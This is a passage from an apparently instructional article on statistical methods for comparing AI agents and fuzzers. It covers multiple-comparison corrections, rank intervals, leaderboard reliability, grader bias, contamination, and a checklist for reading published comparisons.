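On small benchmarks, the normal approximation can also overstate significance. Suppose that on 30 tasks B solves six that A fails, and A solves one that B fails. The normal approximation gives a p-value of 0.044. The exact version of McNemar's test gives 0.125, which is the chance that seven fair coin tosses split six to one or more unevenly. For an interval around the difference in success rates, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model that accounts for both systems attempting the same tasks.

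Miller calculates that, under plausible assumptions, detecting a 3-point gap on new questions with 80% power takes about 970 independent questions, even if scores on each question don't vary between runs. A benchmark of 50 expert-written tasks can still reveal large differences, but no number of repeated runs will let it establish a small difference on new tasks.

### What a buyer, a developer and a safety evaluator need

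A buyer needs a new-task claim, because the system will work on the buyer's own tasks, and the benchmark must resemble those tasks. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, recalculated the scores of 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified so that every software project counted equally. Scores moved by up to 12 points. One agent led another 79.2% to 78.8% on the original mix of tasks but trailed 76.8% to 78.0% after the change. Both gaps were well within the margin of error, but the reversal shows that the order can depend on the mix. A buyer who can collect a few hundred tasks from their own work will learn more from running both systems on them than from more runs of a public benchmark.

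A developer checking whether an update has broken anything that used to work needs a fixed-benchmark claim. The test tasks are the ones that matter, and repeated runs can answer the question. A developer who announces that a new method makes better agents is making a new-task claim and needs the wider interval. Even that interval is too optimistic if the developer tuned the method on the same tasks, because those tasks are no longer a fair sample. The final comparison should use tasks that were not used in development.

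A safety evaluator may need either claim, and the two differ most when the model never fails in testing. Suppose a model refuses 50 harmful requests in all ten runs. For those 50 requests, all 500 attempts count, and the Wilson formula puts the model's average compliance rate below about 0.8%. For other requests of the same kind, there are only 50 independent observations, and the upper limit is about 7%. That limit assumes the requests are drawn at random. People who want to misuse a model will search for requests that work, so its compliance rate on theirs could be much higher.

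## Ranking more than two systems

Ten systems form 45 pairs, and testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about two false differences on average even if all ten were equally good. An evaluator ranking several systems therefore has to limit the errors across all the comparisons together, and a sound ranking often contains many ties. When Zhou and colleagues ranked 16 models on LeetCode problems, they could not tell apart 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking.

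### How false differences add up

With k systems there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs. If ten systems are equally good and each of their 45 pairs is tested at the 5% level, there will be 2.25 false differences on average. These tend to come in groups, because one system's lucky runs affect all nine of its comparisons. Even so, about 63% of such leaderboards would contain at least one false difference, assuming normally distributed scores with the same spread.

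Comparing more systems produces more false differences. The 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified form 8,911 pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level would give about 446 false differences if the submissions were all equally good. Google's *The report*, the guide to FuzzBench's automatic reports, describes a U test at the 5% level for every pair of fuzzers on every target and mentions no correction for multiple tests. With 11 fuzzers and 22 targets, that makes 1,210 tests and about 60 false differences if the fuzzers are all equal.

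Statisticians call the probability of at least one false difference the **family-wise error rate**, where the family is the set of comparisons behind a claim. Huang points out that the family depends on the claim. An ordinary interval is enough for a single pair named in advance, but anyone who declares a winner has to allow for all the comparisons used to pick it.

### Holm's correction

Suppose agents W, X, Y and Z each run the same benchmark ten times. Their mean scores are 34.5%, 33.8%, 32.8% and 32.3%, each with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. The table lists the six pairs in order of p-value from Welch's t-test.

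| Pair | Gap (points) | p-value | Holm's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| W and Z | 2.2 | 0.004 | 0.05/6 = 0.008 |
| W and Y | 1.7 | 0.021 | 0.05/5 = 0.010 |
| X and Z | 1.5 | 0.038 | 0.05/4 = 0.013 |
| X and Y | 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.05/3 = 0.017 |
| W and X | 0.7 | 0.31 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 |
| Y and Z | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

Without a correction, three pairs differ significantly. Holm's method takes the p-values in order, starting with the smallest, and compares each with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons not yet decided. The p-value for W and Z is below its threshold, but the one for W and Y isn't, so the evaluator stops and treats W and Y and all remaining pairs as unresolved. This keeps the family-wise error rate at 5% or less regardless of how the tests are related, and it works with p-values from any valid test.

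The correction also raises the number of runs needed. With ten systems, the first threshold is 0.05/45, or 0.0011. The U test's smallest possible p-value with six runs of each system is 0.002, so each system needs at least seven runs for any pair to pass. If σ is 1.5 points, detecting a 1-point gap at that threshold with 80% power takes 76 runs of each system, compared with 36 when there are two systems.

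Making fewer comparisons is an easier solution. If W is a team's new agent and the others are baselines, only three comparisons matter, and the thresholds are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05. W is then significantly better than both Z and Y. The team must have chosen W as the reference before seeing the results, because if it picks the top scorer afterwards, the other comparisons must be counted too.

### An overall test followed by pairwise tests

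Schloegel and colleagues recommend a two-stage procedure when a study compares more than two fuzzers on a target. The first stage, analysis of variance (ANOVA), checks whether the systems' averages differ by more than the variation between runs would explain. For the four agents, the variance of the averages is 0.98. Multiplied by the ten runs, this is 9.8, and dividing by the variance between runs, 1.5², gives F = 4.3. The p-value is about 0.01, so at least one agent differs from another.

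The second stage identifies which agents differ. The Tukey-Kramer method compares all pairs. If the four agents were equally good, chance would put the best and worst less than 1.8 points apart in 95% of experiments, so the method uses 1.8 points as its threshold. The same threshold works for every pair because no other gap can be larger than the one between best and worst. Only W and Z differ by more than 1.8 points. Dunnett's method compares agents only with a reference system, so its threshold is lower, at about 1.64 points. With W as the reference, the 1.7-point gap between W and Y also exceeds the threshold.

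These thresholds assume normally distributed results. Schloegel and colleagues propose bootstrap versions for fuzzers, whose results are often skewed. The pairwise stage can work like this:

1. Shift each system's scores so that all the systems have the same average.
2. Draw a new set of runs for each system with replacement, and calculate the t-statistic for every pair of interest.
3. Record the largest of these statistics, ignoring the sign.
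4. Repeat this thousands of times, and use the value that only 5% of the recorded maximums exceed as the threshold for every pair.

Taking the maximum corrects for the number of comparisons. The bootstrap still needs ten or more runs of each system, as it does when comparing two.

### Average ranks over many targets

Fuzzing researchers usually want one ranking over many targets, but coverage figures from different targets aren't comparable. A fuzzer may reach 2,000 regions of libpng and 18,000 of curl. FuzzBench therefore ranks the fuzzers on each target, with 1 as the best, and averages each fuzzer's ranks over the targets. This follows a method that Demšar (2006) recommended for machine learning in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*.

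The Friedman test then checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. For k systems on N targets, with average ranks Rⱼ, the statistic is

χ² = 12N/(k(k + 1)) × (ΣRⱼ² − k(k + 1)²/4).

If the result is significant, the Nemenyi test compares all pairs. Two systems differ significantly if their average ranks are at least one critical difference apart:

CD = q × √(k(k + 1)/6N).

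The value of q depends on the number of systems. At the 5% level, it is 2.57 for four systems and 3.16 for ten.

Demšar's example compares four versions of the decision-tree program C4.5 on 14 data sets. The average rank improved from 3.14 for the original version to 2.89 with a setting called cf tuned, 2.00 with another called m tuned, and 1.96 with both tuned. The Friedman statistic is 9.28, which is significant, so some versions differ. But the critical difference for the Nemenyi test is 1.25, and the best and worst versions are only 1.18 apart, so the test doesn't identify which ones differ.

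Demšar got a clearer answer from the same data by comparing only the original version with each of the three tuned ones, using Holm's method. Tuning both settings (p = 0.016, threshold 0.017) and tuning m alone (p = 0.019, threshold 0.025) were both significant improvements. For studies that need to compare every pair, García and Herrera (2008) describe more powerful alternatives to the Nemenyi test in a follow-up to Demšar's paper.

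A critical-difference diagram shows the result on a single line. Each system is placed at its average rank, and thick bars join groups of systems that don't differ significantly. *FuzzBench* (Metzman, Szekeres and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced Google's benchmark, includes one for 11 fuzzers on 22 targets, with 20 runs of each fuzzer on each target. AFL++ ranked first, but a bar joined it to the next six fuzzers, so it was significantly better only than the bottom four.

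They then repeated the whole experiment twice. The table shows the average ranks of the five leading fuzzers.

| Fuzzer | Main experiment | First repeat | Second repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFL++ | 3.68 | 3.55 | 3.43 |
| Honggfuzz | 4.45 | 4.82 | 4.50 |
| Entropic | 4.50 | 4.41 | 4.73 |
| Eclipser | 4.77 | 4.25 | 4.30 |
| AFL | 4.82 | 5.32 | 5.09 |

Eclipser moved from fourth to second, and Honggfuzz moved from second to fourth and then third. Metzman and colleagues report that the groups of statistically similar fuzzers stayed the same each time. The groups were therefore more reproducible than the exact order.

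Extra runs make each target's median steadier, but they don't reduce the critical difference, which depends only on the number of systems and targets. For 11 fuzzers on 22 targets it is about 3.2 ranks, and lowering it to one rank would take about 228 targets. The test treats each target as one observation, so it supports claims about other targets of the same kind. For AI systems, the test suits a collection of a dozen or more benchmarks better than the tasks of one benchmark, where pass-or-fail results would produce mostly ties.

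Some researchers instead count only the targets on which a system's win is statistically significant. Demšar argues that this throws away evidence. If one system beat another on all of 1,000 data sets, but never significantly, luck alone would be very unlikely to produce that result.

### Gaps that average ranks hide

A rank shows which system did better but not by how much. FuzzBench's *edges report* is a preliminary comparison of AFL with a variant called afl_edges on 25 targets. Their average ranks for bugs found are almost equal, at 1.48 for AFL and 1.52 for afl_edges. On the target arrow, AFL found a median of 38 bugs and afl_edges found 37. On grok, afl_edges found four and AFL found one. Both results move the average ranks by the same amount, although the gap is one bug on arrow and three on grok.

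FuzzBench also calculates an average score. It takes each fuzzer's median on a target as a percentage of the best median on that target, then averages these percentages across targets. afl_edges leads by 88.1 to 74.4 on this measure. The two measures can also put different fuzzers first. In the 2021 experiment, AFL++ had the best average rank, but Honggfuzz had the best average score, 97.8 to 96.5. Metzman and colleagues say it is unclear which method is better, and FuzzBench reports both.

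A very bad result on one target can dominate a system's average score, and so can missing results. In FuzzBench's *2024-05-22-bases report* (2024), which covers an unfinished experiment, AFL has results for only six of 23 targets. It came within 4% of the best median on five of those six, but its average score is 21.5 because the calculation counts each missing target as zero. An evaluator should compare systems only on targets where all of them have results.

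### How a new entrant can reorder the others

With average ranks, adding or removing one system can also change the order of the others. In this invented example, fuzzers A and B run on five targets, and then fuzzer C is added.

| | Without C | With C |
|---|---|---|
| Order on targets 1, 2 and 3 | A, B | A, B, C |
| Order on targets 4 and 5 | B, A | B, C, A |
| Average rank of A | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Average rank of B | 1.6 | 1.6 |

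A ranks ahead of B when C is left out and behind B when C is included, although A's and B's own results are the same in both cases. On the targets that B won, C finished between them, so A placed two ranks behind B instead of one. A developer could exploit this by choosing which weaker fuzzers to include.

Adding a third system can also reverse the order of two others by average score, when each score is a percentage of the best result on that target. Suppose A reaches 1,000 regions on one target and 500 on another, while B reaches 600 and 1,000. B leads A by 80 to 75. If C is added and reaches 4,000 regions on the second target and no more than 1,000 on the first, A leads B by 56.3 to 42.5.

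An AI leaderboard that sorts systems by pass@1 avoids this problem, because each system's score depends only on its own results. But new entrants still add comparisons, so a difference that was significant among five systems may not be significant among twenty. Evaluators should fix the list of systems in advance. Anyone who only wants to choose between A and B should compare those two directly.

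### Rank intervals and groups of ties

A rank interval is the range of ranks a system could plausibly hold, and an evaluator can calculate it from corrected pairwise tests. A system's best possible rank is one more than the number of systems significantly better than it, and its worst is the total number of systems minus the number significantly worse. Among the four agents, the Tukey-Kramer method found a significant difference only between W and Z, with W better. W's rank is therefore between 1 and 3, Z's is between 2 and 4, and X's and Y's are between 1 and 4.

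Groups of tied systems are easier to display but often overlap. For example, X is tied with both W and Z, even though W and Z differ. Demšar warns against concluding that a system like X belongs to both groups, because the data are insufficient to place it.

Zhou and colleagues calculated rank intervals with a bootstrap. In each repetition, they drew one new set of problems for all 16 models and ranked the models again. The table shows six of the models.

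| Model | Score | Rank | 95% rank interval | Repetitions in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.7% | 1 | 1 to 3 | 57% |
| o4-mini | 86.1% | 2 | 1 to 3 | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.0% | 3 | 1 to 4 | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.2% | 4 | 2 to 4 | 1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 9 | 8 to 11 | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.6% | 14 | 14 | 0% |

The percentages in the last column add up to more than 100 because tied models share the better rank. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only model with a single plausible rank. Zhou and colleagues could separate three pairs of neighbouring models, which were 6.9 to 8.3 points apart, but not a pair 5.5 points apart. They didn't correct for multiple comparisons. Doing so could have left more pairs unresolved, but not fewer.

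That result concerns new problems. On the 99 problems themselves, many more neighbours differ. In a calculation from the variances that Zhou and colleagues published, nine of the 15 pairs differ significantly at the 5% level, and seven still do after Holm's correction. Neighbouring models within the top four can't be told apart on either the 99 problems or new ones.

### Public agent leaderboards

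Huang applied a similar analysis to public leaderboards for AI agents, again giving equal weight to every part of a benchmark, such as each software project in SWE-bench Verified. Where the published data allowed, Huang resampled tasks to get a 95% interval for the gap between two systems. Huang considered a pair too close to rank if the interval included zero or the gap was under 2 points.

| Leaderboard | Pairs compared | Too close to call |
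|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, ten highest scores | 45 | 39 |
| AgentRewardBench, four web agents | 6 | 2 |
| tau2-bench, four customer-service agents | 6 | 6 |
| DataAgentBench, data-analysis agents | 28 | 10 |

Of the other six SWE-bench pairs, five had a clear winner, and the result for the sixth depended on how much weight each project received. These intervals treat each pair separately. When Huang used the maximum-based bootstrap to cover all 45 comparisons together, none of the pairs had a clear winner.

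The SWE-bench figure is high partly because selecting the ten highest scorers yields systems with similar scores, and because weighting projects equally gives a few tasks from small projects a lot of influence. One of the two submissions tied for first place had an interval of 69% to 83%, about twice as wide as an ordinary interval for its score of 79.2% on 500 tasks. However, Huang reports that other weights and margins also rarely separated the leaders. The intervals apply to claims about new tasks, so repeated runs might still separate some of these agents on the benchmark's own tasks.

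Statistical corrections can't determine what a leaderboard should measure. A rank applies to a model together with its scaffold, settings and grader. On AgentRewardBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first when human experts are the judges, but GPT-4o ranks first when GPT-4o-mini is the judge. On tau2-bench's telecom tasks, o4-mini's pass@1 ranged from 42.1% to 98.9% across four ways of running the test.

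Some leaderboards already release the data needed for a better ranking. FuzzBench reports repeated runs, tests and critical-difference diagrams as standard. SWE-bench publishes the outcome of each task for each submission, which is enough to calculate rank intervals for new tasks. tau2-bench also releases repeated attempts at each task, so its users can estimate how much of a gap between systems comes from luck.

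## Checking a published comparison

A reader can judge a published comparison by checking how many times the researchers ran each system, whether they used a statistical test on the difference, and whether both systems worked under the same conditions. Many papers fail the first two checks. Of 150 fuzzing papers from 2018 to 2023, for example, 63% used no statistical test. More runs and a statistical test don't correct an unfair comparison, though. One fuzzer's lead shrank from 8.44% to 1.69% when other researchers measured it with a neutral tool.

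### How well fuzzing researchers followed the rules

Schloegel and colleagues found 289 fuzzing papers from leading security and software engineering conferences and examined a random 150 of them.

| Shortcoming | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No effect size | 132 | 88% |
| No measure of uncertainty, such as a standard deviation | 109 | 73% |
| No statistical test | 94 | 63% |
| Fewer than ten runs in at least one experiment | 83 | 55% |
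| No details of the seed files | 75 | 50% |
| Rank test with five runs or fewer | 22 | 15% |
| No mention of the number of runs | 21 | 14% |

All 55 papers that named a test used the Mann-Whitney U test. Two in five of them used five runs or fewer, and with three runs of each fuzzer the test can't give a significant result.

A paper without a statistical test can still be right. If one fuzzer finds a bug in all 20 runs and another never finds it, the difference is clear without a p-value. But readers can judge this only if the paper shows how much the results varied, and most papers didn't.

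Statistical tests are more common in evolutionary computation, where algorithms improve candidate solutions through random changes and selection. *Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (2026) reports that 48.81% of 168 papers used a statistical test, but only 13.69% corrected for multiple tests.

### What AI developers and researchers report

No similar survey appears to exist for papers that compare AI systems, or for the model reports and system cards in which AI companies publish test results. The closest is *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Those papers were mainly meant to introduce benchmarks, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the one for fuzzing.

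Some recent papers openly rely on single runs. *OpenClawBench* (2026), which tests the detection of anomalies in agents' behaviour, does so for its headline results. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes single runs as common practice in pretraining, because repeating a full training run is often too expensive. It instead checks whether the same trends appear with different model sizes and training set-ups, which is a reasonable partial substitute. If one method wins in all of eight separate set-ups, luck is an unlikely explanation, since eight fair coin tosses all land the same way less than 1% of the time.

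Published results often lack basic settings too. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, checked 50,461 public results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. The maximum output length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For 180 model-benchmark pairs, both the developer and an outside group had published results. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outside groups' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

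Some settings missing from these records may appear elsewhere, such as in a paper. The project's live tracker, Evaluation Cards' *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, gives a lower figure of 78% of results missing at least one item. But Reuel and colleagues didn't check for random seeds or hardware, so even a complete record might not be enough to repeat a test.

Developers who fine-tune models (train an existing model further for a particular job) rarely report more than one training run. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) looked at 300 fine-tuned models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Only three came with results from more than one run, and none came with an estimate of how often training fails.

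Their own experiments show that a single run can be misleading. They trained the model RoBERTa-large 59 times, with different seeds, to detect false answers. Most runs scored about 0.97, but about one in five fell short of the required score, and several did little better than guessing. A developer who ran the training three times would see no failures about half the time. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, a developer would need 59 runs without a failure.

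### What an error bar shows

Error bars can represent different things. If an agent's scores over ten runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, the bars could extend 1.5 points either side of the average to show the standard deviation, 0.5 to show the standard error of the average, or 1.1 to show a 95% confidence interval. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) reproduces the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, under which researchers should state which kind of error bar they used and what varied.

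According to the newsletter article *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, AI companies' charts often have no error bars, and those that do almost always show standard errors. Standard-error bars can make a difference look more certain than it is. If two systems have equal and independent standard errors and their bars just touch, the p-value for the difference is about 0.16 when the bars show standard errors and about 0.006 when they show 95% confidence intervals.

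### Limits on time and attempts

Repeated runs are misleading if they all stop too early. On nm, AFLFast was significantly ahead of AFL after six hours but significantly behind after 24. On gif2png, AFLFast had found nearly 40 crashing inputs after 13 hours and AFL had found none, but AFLFast's lead at 24 hours was not significant. Klees and colleagues state the nm reversal backwards in their introduction, which is a reason to check a paper's summary against its detailed results.

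Tests of AI agents limit their time, steps, tokens and attempts. Huang found that giving agents four attempts at each task instead of one, and counting any success, raised scores on the customer-service benchmark tau2-bench by 17.7 to 20.4 points. So a system with four attempts could easily outscore a better system with one. None of the agent results that Reuel and colleagues checked included these limits.

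A breakdown of failures helps readers judge whether a limit affected the comparison. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) praises the benchmark AgentBench for publishing how often agents ran out of context or exceeded the task limit. If one agent fails mostly for these reasons and the other doesn't, a higher limit could change which one scores better. A plot of scores against time or cost would show such a change directly.

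### Scoring that favours one system

FishFuzz was the fuzzer whose lead shrank. It ran targets with AddressSanitizer, a tool that adds memory checks to a program, and tracked coverage in those checks as well as in the target's own code. It therefore kept inputs that reached new parts of the checks, while other fuzzers discarded them. Its developers then used FishFuzz's version of the target to measure every fuzzer's coverage.

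Schloegel and colleagues compared the AFL++-based version of FishFuzz with AFL++ on cxxfilt, running each ten times for 24 hours. FishFuzz led by 8.44% with its own version of the target and by 1.69% with a standard one. More runs with the biased measurement would have made the estimate more precise but would not have removed the bias.

Graders can introduce the same kind of error in AI evaluations. On the web-agent benchmark AgentRewardBench, Huang compared two automatic graders with human experts. The benchmark's own scoring program rejected 42.3% of the attempts that experts judged successful. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, accepted 18.0% of the attempts that experts judged unsuccessful. Each grader ranked one of the six pairs of agents in the opposite order from the experts.

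High overall agreement with people doesn't make an AI judge safe to use. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found in simulations that significance tests on raw scores from AI judges produce too many false positives. For many measures of agreement, the risk was highest when the judge and people agreed almost perfectly.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Two systems each give 2,000 answers, 1,000 of them correct. The judge wrongly accepts 120 of system B's incorrect answers and makes no other mistakes. The judge agrees with people 97% of the time, but it scores B at 56% and A at 50%, and an ordinary significance test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.0001. Collecting more answers would make this false difference look more convincing.

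Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, in which people grade a sample of the answers. The evaluator uses this sample to estimate the judge's error, then corrects the scores and accounts for the uncertainty in the correction. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human-graded answers.

### Head starts and weak baselines

Different seed files can give one fuzzer a head start. Schloegel and colleagues examined the published files for PolyFuzz, which tests programs written in more than one language. For the image library Pillow, PolyFuzz had 58 seed files and its competitor Atheris had 39. PolyFuzz's files reached 814 connections between pieces of code before fuzzing began, compared with 218 for the Atheris files. PolyFuzz's developers said they had used the same files for every fuzzer in the original experiment, but they hadn't kept those files, so nobody can check the claim.

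An outdated baseline can also make a new system look better. FuzzJIT tests the JavaScript engines inside web browsers, and its developers reported large gains in coverage over an existing fuzzer, Fuzzilli. Schloegel and colleagues found losses instead:

| JavaScript engine | Reported change in coverage | Change when repeated |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScriptCore | +33% | −2% |
| V8 | +21% | −3% |
| SpiderMonkey | +16% | −12% |

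The researchers suspect that the original comparison used an old version of Fuzzilli, but FuzzJIT's developers did not reply to their questions. The researchers chose the eight papers they tried to reproduce partly because something in the evaluations had caught their attention, so these cases don't show how often fuzzing results fail to reproduce.

A new system's advantage may also come from a part its developers didn't highlight. The fuzzer DARWIN uses an evolutionary algorithm to choose how to mutate inputs. When Schloegel and colleagues replaced that algorithm with random choices, they found no significant difference in coverage. Similarly, an AI agent's lead may depend on its scaffold, as Devstral-2's lead over DeepSWE-preview did. Huang notes that a claim about models alone requires testing several models with each scaffold and several scaffolds with each model.

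Unequal tuning can also distort AI comparisons. A temperature that suits only one model can reverse a ranking, as it did for DeepSWE-preview and Qwen3-32B. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises researchers to describe their tuning procedure and to use the same one for the baseline and the new method.

Developers can also gain an advantage by choosing the best of several training runs. Choi and colleagues found two released models described as the best of three seeds. If scores vary between training seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of three will be about 1.7 points above the average, an advantage that a baseline trained once doesn't have.

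Contamination occurs when a model's training data include the benchmark's tasks or answers. It can give that model an unfair advantage, as better seed files can for a fuzzer. Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of benchmarks reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes contamination more likely. Repeated runs can't detect it, because a model can give a memorized answer every time. Results are more trustworthy on tasks written after both models finished training. If researchers know which tasks leaked, they can also repeat the comparison without them, as Chen did with the 51 leaked cases in the diagnosis benchmark.

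### Other metrics, other benchmarks

Two reasonable metrics can favour different systems. Across ten fuzzers and 24 programs, fuzzers that covered more code also tended to find more bugs, but the fuzzer with the best coverage was not necessarily the best at finding bugs. This is possible because a strong overall trend does little to predict how a few leading fuzzers with similar coverage will rank at finding bugs.

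Unusual metrics deserve particular care. EcoFuzz's developers reported that it found more paths than its competitors from the same number of inputs. When Schloegel and colleagues measured branch coverage over time, EcoFuzz did worse than both AFL and AFLFast on nm and objdump. EcoFuzz's developers replied that they had designed it to find more paths per input. Their result may therefore be correct, but it doesn't show that EcoFuzz would test more of a program in a day.

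Cost can change which AI agent is the best choice. On tau2-bench, Huang found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest success rate among four systems, but o4-mini was cheaper. Someone willing to accept a success rate about 5 points lower to save a dollar per attempt would have been better off with o4-mini.

The benchmark can also favour one system. *Explainable Fuzzer Evaluation* (Wolff, Böhme and Roychoudhury, 2022) compared four fuzzers on the colour library lcms, running each 25 times. AFL++ ranked first and LibFuzzer last when the seed files came from earlier runs of LibFuzzer, but Entropic ranked first and AFL last when they came from AFL. AFL's chance of beating LibFuzzer in a pair of runs fell from 85% with LibFuzzer's files to less than 1% with its own. The researchers suggest that a fuzzer gains less from files that it could have produced itself.

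In a wider experiment with 11 programs, Wolff and colleagues found that LibFuzzer ranked worse on larger programs, while AFL++ ranked better. They also point out the risk that developers will tune a fuzzer to one benchmark. FuzzBench users ran more than 100 experiments on AFL++ in two years, and some worried that AFL++'s developers were fitting it to FuzzBench's targets.

AI benchmarks can have similar hidden features. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that uses easy-to-work-with numbers because students take it without calculators. A model's AIME score may not predict how well it solves similar problems with larger numbers.

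### Conditions that change during a comparison

Undocumented changes to the test environment can create a result. The evaluation of MemLock, a fuzzer that looks for excessive memory use, lowered the memory limit for one target, flex, but the paper did not mention this. Schloegel and colleagues could reproduce the reported crashes only with the lower limit.

AI companies can change a hosted model or its servers at any time, which can distort a comparison if researchers test the two systems on different days. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that check citations, gives a 95% interval of 0.001 to 0.035 for the difference between two tools. The interval excludes zero, so the difference is statistically significant. But the lower end is only 0.001 above zero, which is less than the hosted models' scores drifted between two rounds of data collection, so drift could explain the difference.

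*MagTrace* (2026), which tests systems that extract facts from scientific papers, reports a similar shift. When the researchers repeated one search method on three materials, its average score fell from 0.685 to 0.643. The standard deviations within the two rounds were only 0.031 and 0.021, so the researchers treated differences below about 0.05 as noise. Alternating between the systems is a better safeguard than running all of one first, because any drift then affects both.

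Independent results would help expose such problems, but they are rare. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Different organizations had reported the same metric in 181 groups of results, and 94 of those groups contained scores that differed by more than 5%. Some of those gaps may be due to chance, because the threshold doesn't account for sampling noise.

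### A checklist for readers

1. Identify the claim. Researchers may be claiming that a system is better on exactly these tasks or on others like them, and the claim may concern a model or a whole agent. Guidance from Canada's industry department, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, asks evaluators to state the purpose of a test and the uses it is meant to inform.

2. Count the complete runs of each system. If there was only one, borrow a standard deviation from a similar system on the same benchmark. For example, if one agent scores 36% and another 33%, and similar agents vary by 1.5 points between runs, the p-value for a difference on those tasks is about 0.16.

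3. Find out what varied between the runs. Different sampling seeds show how much one model's answers vary, but only new training runs show how much a training method's results vary. Everything else should have been equal for both systems, including time limits, starting files or prompts, tuning effort and scoring.

4. Check that the test suits the data and the claim. A rank test is a good default for fuzzers and Welch's t-test for total scores on a large benchmark. For a claim about new tasks, the researchers should have analysed the results task by task. Be suspicious of any test that treats repeated attempts at one task as independent.

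5. Look at the size of the difference in ordinary units, with a confidence interval. If the paper gives only standard errors, an interval of about two standard errors either side is a fair approximation when there are many runs.

6. Examine the tasks or targets. Check who chose them, whether the developers tuned their system on them, whether a model could have seen the answers in training, and whether the researchers left any out. Twenty variations of one problem tell a reader less than twenty unrelated problems.

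7. Count the comparisons, including other metrics, settings and versions that the researchers tried. Each one is another chance for a false difference. Neighbours on a leaderboard are often tied once the analysis allows for this.

8. Look for the raw data, ideally the result of every run on every task, along with the code that analysed them. Summary files may not be enough. The researchers behind *HALLMARK* note that readers can't recover its confidence intervals from the published summaries and would need the result for each item to recalculate them.
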